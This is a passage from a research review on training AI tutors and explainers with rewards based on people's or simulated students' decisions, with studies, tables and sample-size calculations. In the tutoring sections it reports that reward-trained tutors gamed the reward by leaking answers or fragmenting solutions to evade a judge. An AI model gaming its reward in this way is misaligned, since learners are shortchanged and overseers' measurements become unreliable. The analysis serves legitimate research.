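The most obvious cause is prior knowledge. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so its expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it is prompted to act like a novice. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this difficulty a "competence paradox". If a stand-in already knows something that people don't, leaving it out of an explanation doesn't make the stand-in's decisions less accurate, so the explainer has no incentive to include it.

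Model students also differ from people in attention and patience. A language model processes every word of an explanation, while Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people often skip explanations and follow the AI's recommendation. Shu and colleagues' volunteers could leave whenever they liked and judged fewer than nine posts each on average. Testing an explanation on a model would reveal little about whether it was too long or dull for people to finish. Instructors in a study by Martynova and colleagues, which *StudentSim* cites, found simulated students overly attentive. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models playing novices reason more coherently and at greater length than real learners.

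People also have misconceptions that models lack or give up too easily. Many of Shu and colleagues' readers seem to have believed that emotional or informal language indicates a human author, and a good explanation of an AI-written post has to overcome that belief. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that models that were supposed to hold a misconception tended to abandon it at any sign of correction and work out the answer from what they knew. A reward based on such a student would be as high for a vague correction as for one that would change a person's mind.

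### Making a better stand-in

One remedy is to calibrate the stand-in on human decisions, as Shu and colleagues did with their main simulator. They later tested it on explanations from four trained models:

| Explainer trained on | Accuracy the simulator predicted | Readers' actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People's decisions | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen's decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| People's preferences | 51.4% | 54.3% |
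| Its own accuracy | 48.4% | 54.7% |

The simulator correctly ranked the explainer trained on people's decisions well ahead of the other three. Its predictions were least accurate for that explainer, whose training had rewarded high predictions from the same simulator. The other three finished within a point of one another, so their order means little. Calibration therefore helps, but it brings back much of the cost that a stand-in was meant to avoid.

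Developers can also weaken the stand-in by using a smaller model, as Joshi and colleagues did, or by restricting what a simulated pupil may know. People who train models to write checkable solutions also use small verifiers, partly in the hope that humans will find the solutions easier to check too. Kenny and colleagues disguised the task instead. One of their human studies taught people to estimate blood alcohol. Language models had probably already seen the standard formula, so the researchers gave them an invented problem of the same form, with inputs named x1, x2 and so on. This makes prior knowledge less useful, but a weakened model may still make different mistakes from a person or fail to use an explanation that people would understand easily.

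Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several different students, which makes a result depend less on one student's peculiarities. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the students share, such as reading every explanation to the end.

Before training on a stand-in, developers can also test whether it predicts which of two explanations helps people more, as Shu and colleagues did with their human-trained simulator. The same test would have shown how well Qwen's decisions predicted which explanations help people.

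## Tutors trained on measured learning

Teachers have long used tests to check whether an explanation worked. Each answer is a right or wrong decision that the pupil makes without the teacher's help. Tutoring is therefore the oldest case of a decision-accuracy reward. Richard Smallwood's 1962 dissertation described a teaching machine that used data from earlier students to choose what to show the next one, and its choices changed as more data came in.

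The basic measure is the learning gain, a pupil's score on a test after teaching minus the score on a similar test before it. Pupils may improve without the tutor, so researchers compare gains between groups. If scores rise from 40% to 65% with a tutor and from 40% to 55% with a textbook (invented figures), the tutor's group gained 10 percentage points more. A delayed test, given days or months after the teaching, measures what pupils still remember. A transfer test uses new problems that depend on the same ideas, so memorising the old answers doesn't help.

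### Choosing what to practise next

The early systems did not write explanations but chose which exercise came next. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson used this approach to teach German vocabulary. His model put each word in one of three states:

- unlearned, so the learner gets it wrong
- temporarily learned, so the learner gets it right but may forget it
- permanently learned

The reward was one point for each word in the permanent state at the end, as measured by a delayed test. At each step, the program showed the word most likely to become permanent after one more presentation. A correct answer during practice earned nothing by itself, because the learner might soon forget the word. Learners did 108% better with the program's sequence than with a random one, and 53% better when they chose the words themselves.

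By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 experiments comparing learned sequences with other ways of ordering lessons. The learned sequence beat every alternative in 21 of them, and there was no significant difference in 10. Most of the rest had mixed results or showed a benefit only for weaker students. Learned sequences succeeded most often with vocabulary and similar material (11 of 14 experiments), for which psychologists have good models of memory. No learned sequence beat every alternative in experiments where topics build on one another, as in mathematics.

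The positive results should be discounted somewhat, because about 70% of the experiments that found a benefit tested the learned sequence only against weak alternatives such as random order. Of the experiments that found no benefit, 35% did the same. Of 15 classroom experiments, three found a clear overall benefit and four found a benefit for only some students.

*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (2020) took learning gain as the goal. Its reward was based on the difference between people's scores before and after an online course, according to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*. The system compared favourably with two other ways of assigning activities when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together, which is a weaker result than a higher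 learning gain alone.

### Rewarding a tutor for a simulated student's success

A language model can hold a whole conversation with a pupil, so it has far more to learn than the order of exercises. Training one on real pupils would take an impractical number of lessons, so Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues used a simulated student in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025). The tutor was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They worked on 10,000 mathematics problems that the student could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time.

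1. The student tries the problem first, or the tutor opens the conversation. They exchange up to 16 messages.
2. The student then answers the same problem several times. The share of correct answers is the solve rate, $r_{\text{sol}}$.
3. A third model judges the whole conversation, checking whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful. It gives two verdicts on each question. If all four are favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
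4. The tutor holds eight such conversations about each problem, and GRPO makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{sol}}-\lambda\,(1-r_{\text{ped}})$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a conversation that the judge rejects.

The size of the penalty $\lambda$ determines when giving away the answer gets a higher reward than acceptable teaching. Suppose a student who has been told the answer always repeats it correctly, and the judge always notices that the tutor gave it away. Telling then gets a reward of $1-\lambda$, while acceptable teaching gets a reward equal to the student's resulting solve rate. With a penalty of 0.5, telling gets the higher reward on every problem where acceptable teaching would leave the solve rate below 50%, and with a penalty of 1 or more it never does.

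Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family counted the conversations that gave away the solution, and another model not used in training scored the teaching quality.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Gave away the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen 7B | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained, penalty 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
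| Trained, penalty 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Trained, penalty 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained, penalty 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Trained, penalty 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| Trained, penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the answer. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of this behaviour and lowered the solve rate by only about 5 points. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the solve rate by almost 10 more points and brought the share of giveaways down to 5.4%. The trend was uneven, since the tutor with a penalty of 1.25 did better than the one with 1.0 on all three measures. Small differences between the trained tutors may therefore be due to chance variation in training.

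Higher teaching scores often came with smaller gains in solve rate. LearnLM, a commercial model built for tutoring, had the best teaching score in this table and the smallest rise in solve rate. A developer who rewarded only the appearance of good teaching could end up with a similar tutor. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the solve rate from the reward, the resulting tutor raised the solve rate by only 7.6 points, compared with 12.6 and 20.5 points for the two closest versions that kept it in the reward.

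### Why solving the same problem is a weak test

The simulated student answers with the conversation still in view, so a tutor can score well by leaking the solution, and the judge blocks only the leaks it detects. Tutors trained with low penalties sometimes broke the solution into fragments such as "2+3=?", despite instructions not to give solutions away. A student can complete such fragments without working out how to approach the problem.

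As in Cetin and colleagues' training, the student model itself doesn't change. Without the conversation, it would solve problems at its original rate, so a delayed test would show no gain however good the tutor was.

A transfer test would still be possible if the student kept the conversation and tried a different problem that needs the same idea. A leaked answer to the first problem would then be of little use. Joshi and colleagues similarly scored explanations by a model's answers to related questions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed transfer test would measure learning better, and that they trained with only one student model and no real pupils.

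Some developers reward individual messages instead. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a method by Scarlatos and colleagues that scores each message by combining its quality with a student model's predicted chance of answering correctly next. Feedback on every message makes training easier but is also easier to exploit, because a hint that makes the next answer obvious scores well even if the pupil doesn't know what to do after that.

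### A simulated student trained on real records

A language model prompted to play a student often performs better than a real student would. *StudentSim* tries to correct this by training simulators on the recorded work of real learners. One person's records are too few to train a model, so training has two stages. For chess, the researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100,000 records from 100 players. They then trained a separate copy for each of 30 other players, using 1,000 of that player's records.

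They tested whether each simulator chose the move its player had made, and whether it corrected a bad move after reading a tutor's advice.

| Simulator | Matched the player's own move | Found the correct move after advice |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 51.5% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student | 23.2% | 71.9% |
| Maia2, a model of human chess moves | 45.4% | 27.2% |

Maia2 cannot read advice, so its score on the second test is only a baseline. The first test compares the simulator with a real person's behaviour, but the second compares it with the chess engine's preferred move. A language model wrote the advice, so there is no record of how the player would have reacted to it. A simulator that followed every hint perfectly would score 100%, although many real players would misunderstand or ignore some hints. The high score shows that the simulator is easy to teach, which may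 make it less like a real pupil.

The researchers then used the simulator from the first stage to train a chess tutor. The tutor is given a position and a real player's mistake, and writes advice. The simulator then chooses a move again with the advice in its input. The reward is how much better the new move is, according to the chess engine Stockfish, multiplied by two scores, one for following the intended teaching style and one for describing the board correctly. Without these scores, the tutor could get the maximum reward by naming the best move.

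Eight competitive players rated the tutors' advice without knowing which tutor had written it. They made 74 sets of ratings.

| Tutor | No misleading error | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Rewarded through GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Rewarded through StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The researchers attribute the improvement to the trained simulator. However, only the StudentSim tutor had the extra scores for style and board description, and its biggest leads were in personalisation and accuracy, which those scores reward directly. It led the GPT-5.4 version by 0.23 points in guidance. A fair test of the simulator would give both tutors similar extra scores. The researchers argue that GPT-5.4 could not support their extra scores, which depend on the simulator's internal state, but a separate model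 could check either tutor's advice.

The ratings also measure only what experts thought of the advice. Nobody tested whether players who read it chose better moves in later games. The study therefore used a simulated student's decisions for training but expert approval for evaluation.

### How well simulated pupils predict real ones

A simulated pupil can seem believable and still be a bad one to train a tutor on. Adak and colleagues distinguish between simulators that might reproduce a real pupil's typical mistakes and questions, their level of ability, or the way they change after different kinds of teaching. As with other stand-ins, training depends most on how the simulated pupil changes. The survey cites comparisons by Scarlatos and colleagues that still find differences between simulated students and real learners in how they talk, what errors they make and how they learn. In another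 study it cites, teachers objected to simulated students' unrealistic language and emotion, as well as the excessive attentiveness mentioned earlier.

The survey also warns about circularity. If similar models act as the student and the judge, they may share weaknesses, and a tutor that exploits these will appear effective both to the judge and in the student's results. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reduced this risk by using a judge from another model family for their final test, but they kept the student model that the tutor had trained with.

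*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among 20 teaching prompts based on the subject and topic of a conversation. The researchers tested it in simulation and then with real pupils. The reward was a language model's rating of the conversation on 14 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the student showed understanding. The researchers weighted each criterion by how well it correlated with human-labelled learning outcomes. The reward was therefore closer to a judgement of teaching quality than to a test result.

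In simulation, the system scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the tutoring company's existing prompt. In a randomised test with 359 Dutch high-school pupils and 656 conversations, it scored 0.565 and the existing prompt scored 0.569. Pupils went on to practice exercises in 19.1% of conversations when the system used its top-ranked prompt, compared with 19.6% for the existing prompt. The rate was 28.1% when the system sampled among prompts, but that difference was not statistically significant. Longer conversations did finish about three messages sooner, with no drop in quality.

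The live version trained in simulation for 2,000 steps, compared with 16,000 for the version that won the simulated test, and it kept learning from real conversations. The experiment therefore can't isolate unrealistic simulated pupils as the cause. It does show that a clear win in simulation doesn't guarantee success in real conversations.

### Trials with real pupils

Few studies measure what people learn. Of the 88 that Adak and colleagues classified, 77 evaluated the quality of teaching, ten measured human learning directly, and one of those ten tested transfer or delayed memory. Evidence on lasting learning is therefore scarce. This doesn't mean the other studies failed, since many of them examined parts of a tutor and did not aim to show that pupils learned more.

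The results so far are mixed. The survey cites controlled studies, including a 2025 randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues, in which well-structured AI tutoring improved learning. The tutor Ruffle&Riley engaged people more than reading did but produced no significant short-term advantage in learning. Long-term access to Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo did not by itself lead pupils to use it for much real tutoring. The survey also cites 2026 work by Oreopoulos and colleagues in which immediate success and later test results did not always improve together, which is a direct reason to distrust a reward given at the end of a lesson.

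The most detailed evidence comes from a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave every pupil the same lectures and the same type of GPT-4o chatbot. They randomly assigned pupils to practise either in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or in one that an algorithm adapted to each pupil. At the end, pupils sat a written exam in person, without digital devices.

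The algorithm did not train on exam scores. Its reward was for matching the difficulty of each problem to the pupil's estimated skill. It represented skill by $E_t$, the number of serious attempts the pupil would be expected to need on a standard problem, and assumed that this number falls with practice:

$$E_{t+1}=c_2+(E_t-c_2)\,e^{-\tau(1.2+a_t)}$$

The pupil starts at $c_1+c_2$ attempts and gradually approaches $c_2$. Here $\tau$ is the speed of learning, and $a_t$ is the problem's difficulty, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). After each problem, a language model counted the pupil's serious attempts, leaving out changes such as corrected typos, and the algorithm updated its estimates of $c_1$, $c_2$ and $\tau$.

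The ideal difficulty $a_t^*$ rises by one each time $(E_t-c_2)/c_1$ falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The reward for each problem is

$$r_t=1-0.25\,|a_t-a_t^*|$$

For a pupil who begins at five attempts and is heading towards one, $c_1=4$ and $c_2=1$. When the estimate reaches two attempts, the fraction has fallen to 0.25, past two of the thresholds. A hard problem now earns 1, and a medium or very hard one earns 0.75. The algorithm simulated ten problems ahead and picked the difficulty with the highest expected total. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, using their judgement and data from a pilot course.

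Pupils given the adapted order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam, after adjustment for their backgrounds and schools. The standard error was 0.067, so the data are compatible with a benefit anywhere from very small to about 0.28. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion depends on how much pupils are assumed to learn in a normal year. The benefit was 0.215 for beginners and close to zero for pupils who already knew some Python.

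The main analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 pupils who took part. It excluded pupils who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or followed a version of the course that was not comparable. Dropout was similar in both groups, which makes it less likely that these exclusions produced the result.

Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but pupils with the adapted order spent longer on the platform and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra effort accounts for almost all of the gain. But the researchers did not assign effort at random, so it may partly reflect other differences between pupils. The adapted group also asked the chatbot better questions, with fewer requests for the answer.

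The chatbot's explanations did not distinguish the two groups. Chung and colleagues separately randomised its teaching instructions, with no meaningful effect on exam results. All the instructions told it to be concise and withhold direct answers, so the comparison covered only a narrow range of styles.

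## Noise, sample size and cost

A claims handler who reads an explanation and rules correctly might have ruled correctly without it, so one decision reveals very little about the explanation. If the handler's chance of being right is $p$, and a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of the score is

$$p(1-p)$$

If a decision is scored 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, and is correct with probability $p$, its score has variance $p(1-p)$. This is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is 50%. The average of $n$ independent decisions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy, that is 5 percentage points for 100 decisions and 2.5 points for 400, since halving the standard error takes four times as many decisions.

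### Comparing two methods

Suppose one group of people gets explanations from method A and another group gets them from method B. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

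The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 5-point difference near 50% accuracy, this gives $7.85\times0.5/0.0025$, or about 1,570.

| Difference in accuracy | Decisions per group, near 50% | Decisions per group, near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 140 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,500 |

The formula helps interpret experiments that found no effect. In the study of persuasive explanations by Marusich and colleagues, each style had 80 readers who made 20 scored decisions each. Even if all 1,600 decisions per style were independent, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more.

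Shu and colleagues' two largest groups, with about 3,800 decisions each, were enough to detect a 3-point difference. HD-RL's lead of almost 9 points over the explainer trained on a language model's decisions is therefore secure. The preference-trained explainer had 1,010 decisions and the untrained one had 821, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 6.6 points, so the 2.8-point gap between them could easily be chance.

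### When decisions are not independent

Some people are better at a task than others, so ten decisions by one person carry less information than one decision each by ten people. If each person makes $m$ decisions, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike two decisions by the same person are. With ten decisions per person and a $\rho$ of 0.05 (an invented value), the factor is 1.45, and the 1,570 decisions become about 2,280. Extra decisions from the same people also bring diminishing returns. At this $\rho$, one person can never be worth more than 20 independent decisions, however long they continue.

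The correction can be much larger. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) analysed a vaccination trial in rural Ghana where people in the same village tended to make the same choice (intraclass correlation 0.65). The main test sample had 1,350 people in 137 villages. By the formula, this sample was equivalent to only about 200 independent people.

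In Shu and colleagues' experiment, repeated decisions by the same person seem to have added little uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for HD-RL, 62.2% to 65.3%, is almost exactly as wide as it would be if the 3,779 decisions were independent. However, the statistical model adjusts for differences between people and between posts, but not between individual explanations. If each post had one HD-RL explanation, about 5.6 people read each one, and a misleading explanation could have led all of them to the wrong decision. HD-RL's performance on new posts is therefore probably somewhat more uncertain than the interval suggests.

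### Scoring a single explanation

A comparison of two methods averages over hundreds of explanations, but training needs a score for each one so that the explainer can learn which of its attempts at the same case to favour.

Shu and colleagues collected about four decisions on each explanation. If readers have a 60% chance of being right with one explanation and a 50% chance with another, and four people read each, the better explanation scores higher 48% of the time, ties 26% of the time and scores lower 26% of the time. For the posts that Shu and colleagues held back to test their simulator, the share of readers answering "AI" differed by an average of 25 points between a post's two explanations. The average difference would have been about 27 points if every reader had flipped a coin.

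Training can tolerate some of this noise. A lucky score pushes the explainer in the wrong direction once, but such errors tend to cancel over thousands of explanations, although cancelling them takes most of the data. If explanations of the same case have true accuracies that average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, only 4% of the variance in scores based on one decision reflects real differences in quality. That share rises to 14% with four decisions per explanation and to 50% with 24.

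Scoring individual explanations reliably takes a lot of data. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) looked for the best hint, or other help, to show after a wrong answer to each science question on an online tutoring platform. The platform picked the help at random about 23.8 million times, and the researchers evaluated 43,355 pieces of help, each with at least 100 recorded uses. An earlier study by Prihar, Haim and colleagues, *Automatic Interpretable Personalized Learning*, averaged 6.5 uses per item, and its adaptive system did only slightly better than random choice.

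Even with this much data, Schmucker and colleagues could not reliably pick the best help by its effect on a student's whole practice session, because too many other things affect a session. For the average question, picking the help that most often led to a correct second attempt worked better, even when the aim was to improve the session. Their final method used a weighted mix of second-attempt success and performance across the session only where a statistical test showed that the data could support it. In a live test covering 166,000 sessions, this method produced significantly better results than random help.

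Success on the second attempt is the less noisy measure, but help can improve it more easily without teaching the student anything. The available help included removing a wrong option and revealing the first letter of the answer, which both make a second attempt easier regardless of understanding. The researchers found that the best help for the second attempt was not always the best for later questions.

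The platform could build up these records because hundreds of students saw the same hint. But a language model writes a new explanation every time, so no record builds up for any one explanation.

### The data budget of HD-RL

Shu and colleagues' settings show what it would take for people to score every explanation during training.

1. A quarter of the 4,520 posts, or 1,130, were set aside for reinforcement learning.
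2. The explainer wrote eight explanations of each post, which makes 9,040.
3. Training went through the posts three times, for a total of 27,120 explanations.
4. At 3.9 decisions per explanation, people would have to make about 106,000 decisions.

The researchers instead collected 21,263 decisions, a fifth as many, to train the simulator. This took four months and 2,452 volunteers. At the same pace, collecting 106,000 would take about 20 months and 12,000 volunteers. Training would also have to pause before each update until the explainer's latest attempts were scored.

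Direct scoring could use one decision per explanation instead of 3.9. It would then need 27,120 decisions, only slightly more than the researchers collected. The simulator's main advantage is that it pools data across readers. One reader's response to a hint about "balanced" phrasing is mostly noise, but the simulator can learn from every reader who saw a similar hint. It can also score any number of further explanations, so a second training run with different settings needs no new decisions. With direct scoring, the researchers would have to collect a new set.

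A smaller budget may be enough for some tasks. For the speeches from Congress, the researchers trained the simulator on 11,615 decisions, and the resulting explainer improved accuracy almost as much as on the Reddit posts.

### What a simulator gives up

A simulator gives the same explanation the same score every time, which removes the random variation between readers. But it also introduces its own errors, which do not cancel out over a long training run. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) makes the same point about surveys. Generating more simulated answers reduces noise but not the mismatch between the model and people, so a very large simulated sample can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion.

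Shu and colleagues used two simulators, one trained to predict a language model's decisions and one to predict people's. The language model's simulator was far more accurate (a log loss of 0.15 against 0.57), but training with it produced much less helpful explanations.

A simulator can also learn chance patterns in its training sample. Batistoni and colleagues trained language models on a fifth of the participants in each of two vaccination trials, then had them predict the results for the rest. In the Swedish trial, a payment had raised vaccination by 1.6 percentage points in the training sample. The models predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points for the remaining participants, but the actual effect was 4.7 points. Across both trials, the data were not sufficient to show that the models forecast the effects better than assuming no effect.

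This is a reason for caution when training a simulator on a few fixed treatments. Shu and colleagues' simulator had an advantage in one respect, since it was trained on more than 5,000 different explanations and could learn from patterns among them.

### Getting more from each decision

Having the same people use both methods keeps differences in their ability from affecting the comparison. In the example with ten decisions per person and a $\rho$ of 0.05, splitting each person's decisions evenly between the methods cuts the number of decisions needed per method from 2,280 to about 1,490. But people may carry over what they learn. Someone who picks up a useful cue from method A may keep using it with method B, which makes the two methods look more alike than they are.

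A before-and-after design reduces the required sample further by having each person answer the same question twice. Suppose an explanation changes 15% of answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, a net gain of 5 points. Detecting that gain takes about 780 pairs of answers, compared with 3,140 decisions in separate groups. Joshi and colleagues collected their data this way. But people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so the design can understate an explanation's effect.

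Taking a majority vote can increase the number of answers needed to compare explanation methods. Joshi and colleagues counted only the majority of five people's answers, which treats a 3–2 vote the same as a unanimous one. Suppose people are right 50% of the time with one explanation method and 60% with another. Detecting the difference takes about 385 answers per method if each answer counts separately, and about 550 if they are grouped into majorities of five.

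Using the same cases for every method prevents one method from getting the easier ones. Shu and colleagues tested all seven conditions on the same 678 posts, and GRPO does something similar in training when it compares eight explanations of one post. Sharing cases also reduces the number of decisions needed, but only by the share of the variance that comes from case difficulty. If that share is a tenth, shared cases reduce the number of decisions by about a tenth, or by more when several people judge each case.

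Researchers can also combine a small human sample with model predictions for a larger set of cases. They average the predictions, then correct that average by the model's average error on the human sample. The correction protects against a biased model, but the gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individual people. In the Swedish trial, Batistoni and colleagues' best models added as much precision as about 250 more participants (15%) would have. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination did nearly as well. In Ghana, where the available information was a poor predictor of who would get vaccinated, the predictions gave no such gain.

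### Adaptive experiments

An equal split gives half the participants the worse explanations until the experiment ends. Adaptive experiments assign more people to whichever version is doing better. A common method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each version, draws one value at random from each range, and gives the next person the version with the higher draw.

Assigning more participants to the version that seems better helps them but weakens the comparison. Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019), in *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, simulated experiments large enough to have 80% power if participants were split equally. With Thompson sampling and right-or-wrong outcomes, power dropped to 57%, because few people see the version that seems worse and the estimate of its success rate stays imprecise.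 Doubling the number of participants brought power back to 79%. False alarms rose from 5.0% to 9.4%, because a version that does badly early on by chance is then shown to too few people to correct the estimate.

Rafferty and colleagues found that false alarms increased further when the participants changed over time, for example when weaker students did their homework first. Suppose two versions are equally good and the system drops one early. That version's record comes mostly from weaker students, while the other version's record also includes the stronger students who come later.

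*Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (Li, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) tested a compromise that also draws a plausible success rate for each version, but assigns the next person by coin flip if the two draws are close. The table shows simulated results for 785 students when one version leads to correct answers 55% of the time and the other 45%. The false-alarm column comes from simulations with no real difference between the versions.

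| Assignment | Power | False alarms | Students given the better version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 80.3% | 5% | 393 | 393 |
| Thompson sampling | 56.4% | 13% | 678 | 421 |
| Compromise | 78.5% | 7% | 541 | 407 |

Thompson sampling produced 28 more correct answers than the equal split, a small gain for so much lost statistical power. It makes more sense for a system that only has to pick a good explanation from a fixed set, like Feng and Boyd-Graber's trivia selector, than for an experiment meant to measure how much better one method is than another.

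### Saving people for audits

Developers can also train on a cheap substitute for human decisions and use people only to audit the result. Near 50% accuracy, an audit needs 785 decisions in total to detect a 10-point improvement and 3,140 to detect a 5-point one, far fewer than the 21,263 used to build the HD-RL simulator. But developers learn from an audit only whether training worked. If the substitute rewards the wrong things, they find out after training is finished, with little information about how to fix it.

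### Money and time

Joshi and colleagues report that their crowdworkers took 37 seconds on average to answer a question, read the explanation and answer again. Pay was above $15 an hour, so each evaluation cost at least 16 cents. The table applies these figures to the amounts of data discussed above. The payments are hypothetical for HD-RL, whose volunteers were unpaid.

| Use of human decisions | Decisions | Hours of work | Pay at $15 an hour |
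|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a 5-point difference | 3,140 | 33 | $490 |
| HD-RL's final experiment | 14,789 | 154 | $2,300 |
| Training HD-RL's simulator | 21,263 | 221 | $3,300 |
| Scoring every explanation directly | 106,000 | 1,100 | $16,500 |

These estimates are low because they leave out platform fees, the paid tests that Joshi and colleagues used to screen workers, and the extra time a long Reddit post would take. Even so, many companies could afford direct scoring on a task that ordinary people can do. The bigger obstacle is waiting for human scores throughout training. Joshi and colleagues considered human scoring infeasible for their own training because it needed new scores so often.

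Expert decisions would be more expensive. If a specialist charged $150 an hour and needed five minutes per case, 21,263 decisions would cost about $266,000.

### The price of preference labels

Preferences can take less data to measure than effects on decisions. One person can compare two explanations of the same post directly, but comparing their effects on decisions usually takes separate readers, because someone who has judged a post cannot judge it afresh. Detecting that 60% of people prefer one method takes about 200 comparisons, while detecting a rise in accuracy from 45% to 55% takes nearly four times as many decisions. Shu and colleagues found a clear preference for their preference-trained explanations from 550 comparisons by 85 people, but could not establish from more than 1,800 decisions whether those explanations helped people more than the untrained model's did.

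Decision scoring also requires establishing the right answers. This cost almost nothing for the Reddit posts, since the researchers knew which posts they had generated. In medicine, it may cost more than the decision itself. Any errors in these reference answers add further noise.

Training the preference reward took only 11% fewer labels than HD-RL. Shu and colleagues used 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people for the preference reward and 21,263 decisions for HD-RL. Each comparison required reading two explanations instead of one, so the total reading time may have been no shorter.

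## Giving more weight to cases where the AI is wrong

If an AI is right nine times out of ten, only a tenth of a recipient's decisions show what happens when it makes a mistake. A decision-accuracy reward that counts every case equally therefore mostly measures how readily recipients accept correct answers. The recipient's accuracy is

$$A=p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

where $p$ is the AI's accuracy, $a$ is the share of its right answers that the recipient accepts, and $r$ is the share of its wrong answers that the recipient rejects. With two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one. With more options, $r$ should count only the cases where the recipient also finds the right answer.

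The rates in this table are invented, and the AI is right 90% of the time.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Accuracy with equal weight on both kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Error-revealing explanation | 85% | 60% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

The persuasive explanation scores higher than the other one on ordinary accuracy, and a recipient who accepted every answer without reading it would score higher still. Giving equal total weight to the cases where the AI is right and the cases where it is wrong reverses the ranking of the two explanations.

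The error-revealing explanation raises decision accuracy by 40 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 10 when the AI is right, so it has the higher ordinary accuracy only if the AI is right less than 80% of the time. As an AI improves, an unweighted reward therefore increasingly favors persuasive explanations, even though the AI's remaining mistakes may be just as harmful.

### Measuring over-reliance

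The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, or $1-r$. But some of those people would have made the same mistake without the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, therefore compare assisted and unassisted people on the cases the AI gets wrong, and count over-reliance only if the assisted people are less accurate.

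Another approach records each person's own answer before showing the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures of this kind, which amount to

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{first answer wrong, AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{kept own right answer}}{\text{first answer right, AI wrong}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 insurance claims. The handler first rules correctly on 12 of them and keeps 6 of those rulings after seeing the AI's recommendation, so RSR is 50%. If the other 14 final rulings are wrong, $r$ is only 30%, partly because the handler had ruled incorrectly on 8 claims before seeing the recommendation.

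*Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that the simpler rates cannot show whether people judged the advice or just happened to agree with it, and describes a study in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. Researchers have not settled on a standard measure. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people can report high trust in an AI without relying on it appropriately, so trust ratings cannot replace measures of reliance.

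### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims in one of five conditions. Some people saw an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. Others saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or passages from Wikipedia. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

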